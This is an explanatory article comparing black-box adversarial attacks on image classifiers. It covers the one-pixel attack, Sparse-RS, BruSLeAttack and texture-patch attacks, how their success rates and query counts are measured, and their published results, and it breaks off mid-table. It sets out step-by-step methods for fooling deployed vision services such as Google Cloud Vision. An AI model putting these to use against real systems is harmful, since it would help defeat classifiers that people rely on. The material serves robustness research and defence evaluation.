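# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers: few-pixel, patch and frequency perturbations compared

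## Black-box attacks and how they are measured

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ambulance". An adversarial example is an image altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still name the right class. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation. Someone who has the classifier's weights can work out a perturbation from its gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each colour value changes. A black-box attacker, who has neither weights nor gradients, can only send images to the target model and read its outputs, or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also fools the target.

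Commercial services such as Google Cloud Vision, which returns labels with confidence scores but keeps its model private, are the usual example of a black-box target. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) put Google's price at $1.50 per thousand queries and estimated that some attacks of the time could cost up to $150 per image. Researchers also use black-box attacks to check defences, since some models look robust only because their gradients are uninformative. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoided gradients for that reason.

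An attacker without access to gradients has to choose what kind of change to search for. The main options are altering a few pixels, replacing the content of one small region (a patch), or adding a pattern made from image frequencies, the coarse and fine waves that together make up a picture. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that each option's strengths come with a particular weakness, though whether this is true depends a good deal on what one measures.

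### What the attacker sees

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Images from ImageNet, the standard research collection with 1,000 classes, are usually input at 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, which gives 150,528 numbers. CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier turns these numbers into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

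A score-based attack sees the class scores for each query. If the score for the correct class, "cat", drops from 0.80 to 0.79, the attacker knows that the last change helped. A label-only attack sees only the top class, which stays the same after almost any small change to a correctly classified image. Label-only methods therefore often start with an image that the model already gets wrong. The Boundary Attack, which *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) cites as a representative early method, then shrinks the perturbation while following the border between the classes.

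Real services often return scores for only the few most likely classes. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed for this case. They adapted a strong score-based attack to it, with 100,000 queries per image and only the top class's score visible. A label-only attack, which ignores that score, still usually did better. Apparently nobody had yet found a good way to use the extra information.

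A transfer attack does not query the target. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then applies it to the target. Suya and colleagues note that success depends on how similar the two models' class boundaries are and how well the perturbation generalises beyond the surrogate. Hybrid attacks such as GreedyPixel use a surrogate to decide which pixels to test first and the target's scores to test them.

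Goals differ as well. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class.

### The margin loss

Most of these attacks solve some version of the same problem. Write *x* for the original image, *δ* for the perturbation, and *T* for the set of perturbations that the rules of the attack allow. The attacker looks for the *δ* in *T* that makes the margin of *x* + *δ* as small as possible, where

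**margin = score of the true class − highest score among all the other classes**

and *x* + *δ* must still be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues write the query budget into the problem as a further constraint. For untargeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use this margin, as do Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*. Suppose a model knows three classes and the image shows a cat:

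| Image | Cat (true class) | Dog | Fox | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Altered, version A | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Altered, version B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

A negative margin means that some wrong class outscores the true one. Since the classifier always picks the highest score, it must then pick wrongly. A positive margin means that the true class beats even its closest rival, so the prediction is right. (At exactly zero there is a tie, which Wang and colleagues count as correct.)

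Versions A and B also show why the true class's score is a poor measure of success. In version A, the score for "cat" has fallen by more than half, but the model still predicts "cat" because the lost score was split between "dog" and "fox". In version B, the score for "cat" is higher than in A, yet the model predicts "dog". Guo and colleagues minimise the true-class score in their untargeted attack as a simpler objective, but they stop only when the predicted class changes.

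An attacker who wanted "fox" would have failed with both versions, because fox must score higher than cat and dog. For targeted attacks, Croce and colleagues switch to the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the chosen class's score rises relative to all the others.

In random search, a very simple method, the attacker proposes a change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The method works with any constraint, as long as the proposed changes satisfy it, so almost the same loop can be used for quite different attacks.

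### The size of a change

Three norms do most of the work of defining *T*. L0 counts the changed pixels. L2 is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to colour values. L-infinity is the largest change to any single colour value. An L0 budget leaves the strength of each change free, and an L-infinity budget leaves the number of changes free, so the two can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders:

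| Perturbation of a 224 × 224 image | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 4/255 | 50,176 | 6.1 | 0.016 |
| 50 pixels change without limit | 50 | up to 12.2 | up to 1 |
| New content fills a 20 × 20 patch | 400 | up to 34.6 | up to 1 |

The whole-image change is about a thousand times larger than the 50-pixel change when measured by L0, but it can be some sixty times smaller when measured by L-infinity. Values in one norm can't be converted into the other, so comparing attack families requires an outcome they all share, such as how visible the result is.

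Some authors apply L0 to colour values instead of pixels, and 50 pixels contain 150 colour values. Croce and colleagues warn that results under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

The patch constraint also requires the changed pixels to form one connected region, usually a square. The attacker may replace the region's content freely and, in many attacks, also chooses its location. A 20 × 20 patch satisfies an L0 budget of 400 pixels (0.8% of the image).

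None of these measures depends on what the picture shows, although the same speck stands out more on a clear sky than on gravel. Two automatic measures are designed to match human perception more closely. SSIM (Structural Similarity Index Measure) slides a small window over both images and compares brightness, contrast and local pattern. Identical images score 1. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) feeds both images to a neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, using weights fitted to human judgements. Identical images score 0. High SSIM and low LPIPS indicate a subtle change.

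Measures of how visible an attack is can disagree. On an ImageNet model, Wang and colleagues compared AutoAttack, a gradient-based attack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, with BruSLe, which changed 50 pixels with no limit on how much each pixel changed. BruSLe was subtler by SSIM (0.977 against 0.955), but AutoAttack was subtler by LPIPS (0.034 against 0.062). Anyone claiming that one attack is less visible than another should probably name the measure they used.

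### Counting successes and queries

The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal, counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Images it already got wrong would otherwise count as successes even if the attack did nothing. Croce and colleagues sometimes report robust error instead, the model's total error rate on the attacked images, including the mistakes it would have made without the attack.

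Query counts are more treacherous. Each attack has a query budget, often 10,000 per image, and some images survive it. The average can cover only the successes, or it can include each failure at the full budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the first method when they compared their attack with a frequency-based one from Guo and colleagues, SimBA-DCT, on an ImageNet model called Inception v3:

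| Way of counting | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Average over each attack's own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| Average with failures counted at 10,000 | about 3,970 | about 1,730 |
| Average over images on which all compared attacks succeed | 647 | 352 |

The first average makes SimBA-DCT appear to need far fewer queries than Square Attack, partly because it leaves out the hard images on which SimBA-DCT fails. Square Attack succeeds on many of those images but needs many queries to do so, which raises its average. With either correction, Square Attack has the lower query count.

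When each failed attack is counted as using the full query budget, the average number of queries depends on that budget. Wang and colleagues' figures for GreedyPixel appear to follow this convention. When they raised the budget on CIFAR-10 from 5,000 queries to 10,000, success rose from 92.6% to 99.6% and the average from 1,863 to 1,993. If those averages covered only successes, the newly broken images would have needed an average of about 3,700 queries, which is impossible because all of them had already survived 5,000. On ImageNet, the paper reports an average of 13,152 queries at 60.0% success under a budget of 20,000. The average over successes alone would be roughly 8,590. Comparing the 13,152 figure with a successes-only average from an older paper would therefore make GreedyPixel look worse than it is.

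A few images that take very many queries can also raise the average, so Guo and colleagues prefer the median. But if failed attacks are counted at the full query budget and more than half of the attacks fail, the median equals the budget.

### The shape of the steps and the shape of the result

An attack's search steps can differ greatly from the perturbation it produces, though people often take a description of the search to apply to the final image too. Square Attack is the clearest example. Each step picks a square somewhere in the image and resets the colours inside it. On a 224-pixel-wide image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3 as the search goes on. But the L-infinity version starts by laying vertical stripes over the entire image, and when it ends, nearly every colour value is at the full permitted distance above or below the original.

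Perturbations of the same size can also be spread very differently over the image, as the method of Guo and colleagues shows. It adds or subtracts one pattern at a time from a fixed set of orthogonal directions, which can be either single colour values or the cosine patterns of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a weighted sum of waves. With their step size of 0.2, a thousand accepted steps give an L2 of about 6.3 for either set. If the steps use single colour values, the attack changes 1,000 of the 150,528 values by 0.2 each. With cosine patterns, even one step faintly changes the whole picture, and a thousand add up to a dense perturbation of low amplitude.

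Wang and colleagues class Square Attack as region-based, which accurately describes its steps. However, its visible artefacts spread across the whole image, so they are weak evidence about patch attacks, which leave everything outside the patch unchanged. Comparing GreedyPixel with few-pixel attacks requires similar care. It works pixel by pixel at eight queries each, so its average of 1,997 queries on CIFAR-10 corresponds to testing about 250 of the 1,024 pixels, a much denser search than that of an attack that may change only ten.

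### The claimed trade-off

Wang and colleagues write that attacks on single or few pixels offer "fine-grained control but lack adaptability". In their account, patch (region-based) attacks mainly gain efficiency and frequency attacks mainly gain transferability, but both use larger and less exact perturbations. Control, adaptability, efficiency and transferability need precise definitions before evidence can count for or against these claims.

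Precision can mean changing few pixels or making a change that nobody notices, and an attack can achieve one without the other. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) uses SSIM to criticise Sparse-RS, a few-pixel attack, for distorting images heavily. Wang and colleagues observe that BruSLe alters fewer pixels than GreedyPixel but is easier to see. It is more useful to compare visibility, by human judgement or a perceptual measure, among attacks with similar success rates, and to report the pixel count separately.

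Flexibility is the vaguest of the four. A workable definition is the range of goals and settings in which a family has an attack that often succeeds: targeted attacks, universal perturbations (one perturbation for many images), label-only access, and objects in the physical world. If a family has no such attack for one of these, the task could be impossible for that family, or it could be that nobody has tried.

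Efficiency means the number of queries an attack needs to reach a given success rate, on the same images and under the same budget, with failures counted. Ranking attacks by running time can give a different winner. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that GreedyPixel needed 1,997 queries on average, while MCG, an attack that trains a generator beforehand, needed 745. GreedyPixel still finished sooner, in 1.8 seconds against 3.7, because it sends its eight queries per pixel in parallel. An attacker who pays per query would care about the query count.

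Transferability is the success rate on a target that the attacker never queried. The choice of models can matter as much as the attack. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a transfer attack called DeCoWA fooled one ImageNet model 8.0% of the time and another 36.6%, with the same surrogate and perturbation size limit. Comparing two attack families on transferability therefore requires the same surrogate, the same target and some common limit on how much the image may change.

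## Changing one pixel or a few dozen

A few-pixel attack leaves almost the whole image unchanged. If an attacker changes 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, the other 50,126 keep their original values. The changed pixels are usually scattered, so they hide very little of the object, whereas a patch can cover a part that the classifier needs. The attack's budget is the number of pixels it may change, so anyone can check that it kept to the budget by comparing the two images, without a perceptual model or a judgement about how much colour change is too much. The count also gives a clear description of a model's fragility, such as that it fails when 50 pixels change.

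The difficulty is finding the right pixels to change. There are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels out of 50,176, even before the attacker picks colours. Most progress since 2017 has come from better ways of guessing where the right pixels are.

### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that changes just one pixel, the fewest possible, to any colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so trying every option would require about 17 billion queries.

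They used differential evolution instead, an optimisation method that improves a whole population of guesses at once and needs only the model's scores. Each guess, or candidate, consists of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its red, green and blue values. The search runs as follows:

1. Create 400 candidates, with positions spread evenly over the image and colour values drawn from a bell curve centred on 128 (the scale runs from 0 to 255).
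2. Apply each candidate to the image, query the model, and record the probability of the class that the attacker wants.
3. Build 400 children. For each child, pick three candidates at random, take one of them, and add half the difference between the other two.
4. Query the model with each child. If the child scores better than its own parent, it replaces that parent.
5. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or stop early once the wanted class passes 50%.

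Suppose step 3 starts from the candidate (12, 20, 200, 90, 40), and the other two are (16, 8, 220, 100, 60) and (10, 14, 180, 160, 20). Half their difference is (3, −3, 20, −30, 20), so the child is (15, 17, 220, 60, 60), a reddish pixel a few places away from the starting one. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign where the subtraction should be, but they call the rule the usual one, and the usual rule subtracts.)

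In the early rounds, the candidates are spread across the image, so the differences between them are large and the children land far away. As the survivors gather around a few good spots, the differences shrink, and so do the steps. Because each child competes only with its own parent, one early success can't take over the population.

A full run takes about 40,000 queries, and Su and colleagues report averages of 12,400 to 20,000 on their three CIFAR-10 networks.

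### What the success rates mean

The best-known result is that changing one pixel was enough to fool the classifier on 68.36% of CIFAR-10 images. This is an average over three fairly small networks, each tested on 500 images. The attackers ran nine targeted searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as a success if any search worked. Surveys sometimes quote 70.97%, which comes from an earlier version of the same paper.

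However, these images came from a version of the test set on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. When Su and colleagues repeated the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set, it succeeded much less often:

| Network | One-pixel attack, Kaggle images | Random guessing, Kaggle images | One-pixel attack, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
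| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

Part of the gap comes from how they counted successes. On the Kaggle set they attacked every image, including those the network already got wrong, and treated the network's own prediction as the true label, whereas on the original set they attacked only correctly classified images. The networks classified about 85% to 88% of images correctly before the attack, so this difference can't explain much of the gap. Even if every misclassified image had counted as a success, leaving them out would lower AllConv's rate only to about 64%.

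The images probably matter more. Kaggle's organisers had added altered pictures to the set, and Su and colleagues noticed rotation, clipping, blurring and a few random bad pixels. The networks were less confident about such images, which suggests that many of them already lay close to a class boundary, where a small change can alter the label. The researchers also made small changes to the networks between the two experiments, so the images weren't the only difference. For ordinary images, though, a quarter to a third is a fairer summary than two thirds.

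Random guessing also did surprisingly well on two of the Kaggle networks, so pixels that change the answer can't have been very rare there. (The paper gives the budget for random guessing both as 100 tries per image and as 80,000 evaluations, so the comparison with differential evolution is rough.)

On ImageNet, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 16.04% of a sample of 150 images, with a sampling error of about six points either way. The target was AlexNet, an old network that classified only 57% of the test images correctly. The rate was lower than on CIFAR-10, possibly because one pixel makes up a fiftieth as much of a 227 × 227 image and so has less influence. But there were also fifty times as many positions to search with the same search effort, so differential evolution may have missed pixels that would have worked. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The 16% is best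 read as a lower bound for that network, and as a sign that one pixel is usually too few for a large image.

Changing three pixels instead of one raised the attack's success rate against AllConv on the Kaggle images from 68.7% to 86.5%. Su and colleagues list an earlier black-box attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan that changed 30 to 33 pixels, about 3% of a CIFAR-10 image, and had a 98% success rate.

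The attack's success also depends on which wrong class the attacker chooses. Changing one pixel often made the classifier label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. For an average Kaggle image, the attack could produce only about two of the nine wrong labels, though there were exceptions, such as a picture of a dog for which it could produce all nine.

### How one pixel can change the prediction

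It's strange that changing one pixel in a thousand can change a classifier's output. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) traces what happens to that change through the layers of a network.

These networks are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Each number depends only on a small window of the input, called its receptive field. With 3 × 3 filters, one changed pixel falls inside nine overlapping windows, so it alters a 3 × 3 area of the first layer's maps. Each position in that area falls inside nine windows of the next layer, so the affected area grows to 5 × 5, then 7 × 7, and so on.

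A propagation map measures how strong the change is as it spreads. Vargas and Su ran the original and the altered image through the same network and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. For layer *i*, the map's value at each position is

**PMᵢ = the largest value, over all filters *k*, of (original feature mapᵢ,ₖ − altered feature mapᵢ,ₖ)**

A second version takes the average over the filters instead of the largest value.

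They applied this to ResNet, a much deeper network than those in the original attack, again on CIFAR-10. In a successful attack, the change began as a small spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. In places, the difference came close to the largest value the layer produced for the original image. So the extra depth did not cancel the effect of changing one pixel.

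Many failed attacks looked much like the successful one. In a picture of a horse, the change spread at least as strongly, and the model's confidence dropped from 99% to 52% without the prediction changing. In a picture of an aeroplane, the change also spread widely, but confidence fell by only one percentage point. In a picture of a cat, however, the change had almost no effect by the last layer. Over 1,000 trials, of which 318 succeeded, the average size of the difference did not separate successes from failures, although the successful pixels tended to be nearer the centre of the image. The maps therefore show how a change to one pixel can reach the output, but not which pixel will change the prediction.

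A simpler experiment says more about where the weakness lies. Vargas and Su took the successful attacks from 5,000 images and tried each winning colour in a different place:

| Network | Original attack | Same colour on a random pixel | Same colour on an adjacent pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 4.9% | 33.1% |
| ResNet | 33% | 3.1% | 31.3% |

The last two columns give the share of successful attacks that still worked after the move. Attacks moved to a random position almost never worked, but those moved to an adjacent pixel worked nearly a third of the time, without any new search. Adjacent pixels share most of their receptive fields, so Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields and not individual pixels. That seems right but incomplete. Exact position still matters somewhat, since just over two thirds of the attacks moved to an adjacent pixel failed.

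This clustering probably also helps the attacker, because it makes moving a promising pixel slightly worth trying, and differential evolution does this in its later rounds. If good positions were isolated, a search could find them only by chance.

### Swapping pixels with Sparse-RS

CornerSearch, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, tests every pixel separately and then combines the best ones. At each pixel it tries the eight corners of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are each 0 or 1 (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta). On a 224 × 224 image, this first phase takes 401,408 queries, and an untargeted attack may then use another 200,000 to test combinations.

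The few-pixel version of Sparse-RS skips the first phase altogether. Croce and colleagues apply random search to whole sets of *k* pixels:

1. Choose *k* pixels at random and set each to a random corner of the colour cube.
2. Restore the original colour of some of these pixels. Choose the same number of untouched pixels and give them random corner colours.
3. Query the model. If the margin falls, keep the new set. Otherwise go back to the old one.
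4. Repeat, swapping a smaller share of the pixels as the search goes on, until the prediction changes or the queries run out.

With *k* = 50 and a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack starts by swapping about eight pixels at a time, then four after 50 queries, two after 1,000, and one after 4,000. A pixel that stays in the set keeps its colour, so the attack can recolour it only by dropping it and drawing it again later.

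When Croce and colleagues held the share of pixels swapped constant instead of shrinking it, large swaps lowered the success rate, presumably because they kept breaking up sets of pixels that nearly worked. Small swaps succeeded about as often as the shrinking schedule but needed more queries.

From the first query, the attack changes as many pixels as it is allowed and sets each to an extreme colour, because a larger change should cause a misclassification sooner. It therefore does not try to find the smallest number of pixels that would work. Patch-RS, from the same paper, uses almost the same loop for a patch.

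Croce and colleagues tested the attack on two ImageNet models with up to 10,000 queries per image:

| Pixels changed | Model | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | VGG | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| 50 | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| 150 | VGG | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| 150 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

With 50 pixels, the robust error is 98.2% on VGG and 95.8% on ResNet-50. The query averages count each failure as the full 10,000 queries. On VGG, half of the images needed at most 88 queries, but a minority needed so many that the mean was more than eight times that. The success rates varied little with the random seed, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point over ten runs.

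With 600,000 queries, CornerSearch reached a robust error of 82.0% on VGG and 72.0% on ResNet-50, though the computation required limited Croce and colleagues to testing it on 100 images. Ranking pixels by their individual effects takes many queries and is apparently a poor way to find pixels that work well together.

Sparse-RS also beat the white-box attacks in this comparison, even though they had access to the model's weights and gradients. The best white-box attack under the 50-pixel limit was PGD₀, with a robust error of 87.0% on VGG and 81.2% on ResNet-50. Croce and colleagues ran a second comparison that limited attacks to 50 colour values instead of 50 pixels. Sparse-RS still came first, with 92.8% on VGG and 88.8% on ResNet-50, but PDPGD, the best white-box method, was close behind at 89.6% and 87.2%.

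A few-pixel attack has to choose which pixels to change and then change them a lot. The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to this because it is accurate only for small changes. Methods such as PGD₀ take a gradient step over the whole image and then cut the perturbation back to the permitted number of pixels, which can undo much of what the step achieved. The result is therefore better evidence that white-box few-pixel attacks were weak at the time than that knowing the weights is useless. Either way, running the black-box attack too is worthwhile when testing a model's robustness, even with full access to the model.

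### A query bound for a linear model

Croce and colleagues examine why random swaps might work so quickly by analysing a simple case, a linear model with two classes whose inputs are all either 0 or 1. Flipping an input changes the margin by that input's weight, whatever the other inputs are. An attacker who knew all *d* weights would flip the *k* inputs that lower the margin most. Measuring every weight takes about one query per input, or 150,528 for the colour values of a 224 × 224 image.

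The attacker can save queries by settling for less than the best. Suppose that any *k* inputs from among the best *m* will do. If the search swaps one input at a time, the expected number of queries satisfies

**expected queries < (d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)**

The reasoning resembles the coupon collector's problem. Suppose the current set of *k* inputs contains *i* good ones. A swap adds another if it removes one of the *k* − *i* bad inputs, with probability (*k* − *i*)/*k*, and brings in one of the *m* − *i* good inputs outside the set, with probability (*m* − *i*)/(*d* − *k*). The expected wait for such a swap is the reciprocal of the product of these probabilities. The number of good inputs never falls, because the search accepts a swap only if the incoming input has a better weight than the outgoing one. Summing the waits from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k* − 1 gives the expected total,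 and the bound is a simpler expression that is always larger.

With *d* = 150,528, *k* = 50 and *m* = 15,000, which means accepting anything in roughly the best tenth, the bound is

150,478 × 50 × 5.91 / 14,950 ≈ 3,000 queries.

The exact sum is lower, about 2,260. The first good input takes around ten queries, since about one input in ten is good and it can replace any member of the set. The last takes around 500, because only one swap in 50 removes the remaining bad input and only about one in ten adds a good one.

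These inputs are colour values, three per pixel, so changing 50 pixels means *k* = 150. The bound then rises to about 10,600, still far below 150,528.

Random swapping saves queries only when *m*, the number of acceptable inputs, is large. An attacker who insisted on the very best 50 inputs would need about 12 million queries, far more than the 150,528 it takes to measure every weight. With *k* = 50, the bound drops below 150,528 only once *m* passes about 350. The ImageNet results suggest that real classifiers have many acceptable inputs.

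The bound doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, because the effect of one pixel there depends on the others, so there is no fixed set of good pixels to collect. Croce and colleagues point out that most modern networks are piecewise linear, which makes the analysis approximately true in a small enough neighbourhood of the image. But setting a pixel to pure red or black is a large change that may well leave that neighbourhood. The real attack also swaps several pixels at a time early on, and it stops as soon as the prediction changes instead of waiting for a complete set of good pixels. Stopping early may help explain why its median is 88 queries and not thousands.

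### Learning from failed swaps with BruSLeAttack

Sparse-RS discards most of the information it gathers. If dropping a pixel weakens the attack, the search undoes the swap and may soon try dropping the same pixel again. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) records such failures and uses them to choose the next swap. Wang and colleagues call this attack BruSLe.

They first remove the choice of colour. Before the search begins, the attacker makes a second image of the same size, in which every pixel has a random corner colour. This synthetic image stays fixed. The only remaining decision is which pixels to copy from it into the original, so a candidate is just a grid of zeros and ones:

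**altered image = u × synthetic image + (1 − u) × original image**

Here *u* is 1 at each replaced pixel and 0 everywhere else. Each position now has one possible new colour, where Sparse-RS allows eight.

The method is Bayesian in the sense that the attacker holds a provisional belief about how much each pixel matters and revises it after every query. Technically, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which stores one positive number per pixel. The larger a pixel's number, the more likely the attack is to select that pixel. Two counts determine how the number changes. Let *n* be the number of rounds in which the pixel was in the set, and *a* the number of times that removing it failed to lower the loss. The attacker adds

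**s = (a + 0.01) / (n + 0.01) − 1**

to the pixel's starting number. Take a pixel that has been through ten rounds. If eight attempts to remove it failed, *s* is about −0.2, and the attack will tend to keep the pixel. If only one attempt failed, *s* is about −0.9, and the attack will tend to give it up. A pixel that has never been in the set has *s* = 0, so the search still has a reason to try new ones. (The printed formula for *a* counts pixels that were added, not removed, but Vo and colleagues describe it in words as above, and only that reading fits their argument.)

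Each round then works like this:

1. Keep most of the current pixels, favouring those with high numbers.
2. Fill the free places from outside the set. Favour pixels with high numbers, and also pixels whose synthetic colour differs strongly from the original one, since a bigger change should move the image further towards a class boundary.
3. Query the model and keep the new set if the loss falls.
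4. Update the counts. As the rounds go by, replace fewer pixels at a time.

The record is imperfect because when a round removes five pixels together and the loss rises, it marks all five as important, though perhaps only one was. These errors should average out over many rounds, and the problem shrinks as each round swaps fewer pixels.

Vo and colleagues compared the two attacks mainly on targeted attacks, which are harder. They used 200 ImageNet images with five target classes each:

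| Model | Pixels changed | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 4,000 | 49.9% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 10,000 | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 200 | 10,000 | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| Vision Transformer | 500 | 10,000 | 74.3% | 86.8% |

On ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack's advantage over Sparse-RS is largest when the attack can make few queries but change many pixels. Sparse-RS nearly catches up when given enough queries, as one would expect if the record mainly helps avoid wasted swaps. The difference is smaller in untargeted attacks. With about 40 pixels and 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 90.8% of images against ResNet-50, and Sparse-RS on 86.8%.

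These targeted results count against the complaint that few-pixel attacks lack adaptability, since the attack can produce a chosen wrong class 97.7% of the time. Targeting a class takes many more pixels, though. The attack uses 500, which is still only 1% of the image but well over a few dozen.

BruSLeAttack's gain over Sparse-RS must come from how it chooses pixels, rather than from its synthetic image, which makes the search space smaller. Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS the same kind of synthetic image, and it didn't help. With 200 pixels and 4,000 queries, the modified version succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the normal one and 57.3% for BruSLeAttack. BruSLeAttack chooses pixels using a preference for strongly different colours as well as its record of failures, and Vo and colleagues found that it performed poorly at small pixel budgets without that preference.

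The Vision Transformer resisted attack better than ResNet-50 throughout. A transformer divides the image into tiles and combines information from all of them from the early layers on, whereas a convolutional network starts with small windows and combines them gradually. Vo and colleagues suggest that drawing on the whole image makes a handful of odd pixels less damaging, which fits Vargas and Su's finding about receptive fields. The transformer was still vulnerable, however. In the untargeted setting, changing about 100 pixels with 5,000 queries fooled it on 92.6% of images.

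They also ran the one-pixel attack again, on a ResNet-18 that classifies 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly, with 1,000 queries per image:

| Pixels changed | One-pixel attack and its extensions | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 41.9% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 86.4% |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages differential evolution. With the original population of 400, a thousand queries would cover only the starting candidates and less than two rounds of children. BruSLeAttack has only 1,024 possible one-pixel changes on such a small image, one for each position, so the same budget could cover nearly all of them. The three-pixel and five-pixel rows are more informative because there are far too many combinations to try them all. The experiment does confirm that the weakness was not limited to the small networks of 2017, since a considerably more accurate model still failed on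 more than a quarter of the images after a change to one pixel.

Vo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returns scores for a varying number of labels and doesn't present them as probabilities. They therefore minimised the gap between the top label's score and the target label's. With up to 5,000 queries and about 250 changed pixels, BruSLeAttack reached the target label on all eight images shown, while Sparse-RS failed on four. Eight images are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attack can work on a commercial service that returns incomplete scores.

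Later researchers have mostly used BruSLeAttack as the few-pixel method to beat or defend against. Wang and colleagues chose it because it had higher success rates than earlier methods such as the one-pixel attack. *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, still described it as the state of the art among sparse ones. Its tests allowed 10 or 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 300 on ImageNet, and the proposed defence resisted BruSLeAttack better than other randomised defences. Neither paper presents a stronger attack under the same fixed pixel count, so BruSLeAttack's 2024 results are probably still close to the best that few-pixel attacks can achieve.

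## Covering a small region with a patch

A patch attack replaces every pixel in one small region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. In the main black-box tests, the region is a square of 20 × 20 pixels, which is eight times the 50 pixels that Sparse-RS needs and is visible to anyone who looks at the picture. However, the attacker has far fewer positions to choose from, because a 20 × 20 square fits into a 224 × 224 image in 205 × 205 = 42,025 places, whereas there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 separate pixels. The attacker still has to colour 400 pixels, but can colour neighbouring ones together, in large blocks at first and smaller ones later.

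Someone could also print a patch and stick it onto an object, whereas fifty coloured dots scattered over a photograph have no obvious physical counterpart. A patch can be conspicuous and use the most extreme colours available, because a person who sees a garish square in the corner of a cat photo still sees a cat. Its visibility matters only if somebody checks the images, and many classifiers run without human review.

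### From plain rectangles to textures

The first black-box patches were plain rectangles. Fawzi and Frossard (2016) covered parts of the image with single-colour rectangles and searched for their positions and shapes by random sampling. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) reran this method with three grey rectangles per image, drawing 10,000 samples for each image and keeping the best. The rectangles fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but they covered 18% of the image on average, so they may simply have hidden the object.

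PatchAttack replaces the random sampling with reinforcement learning, in which a small neural network (the agent) learns from rewards which actions pay off. In the single-colour version, the agent chooses the corners of each rectangle one coordinate at a time. The attacker then queries the model with the resulting image and computes

**reward = ln(1 − score of the true class) − covered area / σ²**

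where σ sets how heavily large rectangles count against the agent. If the score for "cat" falls from 0.80 to 0.36, the first term rises from −1.61 to −0.45. The attacker adjusts the agent so that choices that earned high rewards become more likely, and repeats. The agent starts afresh for each image, so all of its learning comes out of that image's query budget.

The second version adds texture. A grey rectangle can only remove information, while a piece of leopard skin also gives the classifier evidence for a wrong class. Before attacking anything, Yang and colleagues built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

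1. Run training images of the class through VGG-19, a standard network, and mask out the areas that mattered little to its prediction.
2. Record which of the network's features tend to occur together, regardless of where in the image they occur. These records, called Gram matrices, describe texture without describing shape.
3. Group the records for each class into 30 clusters.
4. For each cluster, start from random noise and adjust it until its own Gram matrices match the cluster's.

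During the attack, the agent makes five choices per patch: two coordinates for its position in the image, one texture from the dictionary, and two coordinates for where to crop that texture. The patch size is fixed, so the area penalty is no longer needed. If one patch isn't enough, a new agent adds another to the already patched image, up to a set maximum.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, of which ResNet-50 classified 72.8% correctly before the attack, the versions compare as follows:

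| What the attack places | Accuracy afterwards | Average area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, random sampling | 0.4% | 18.1% | 10,000 |
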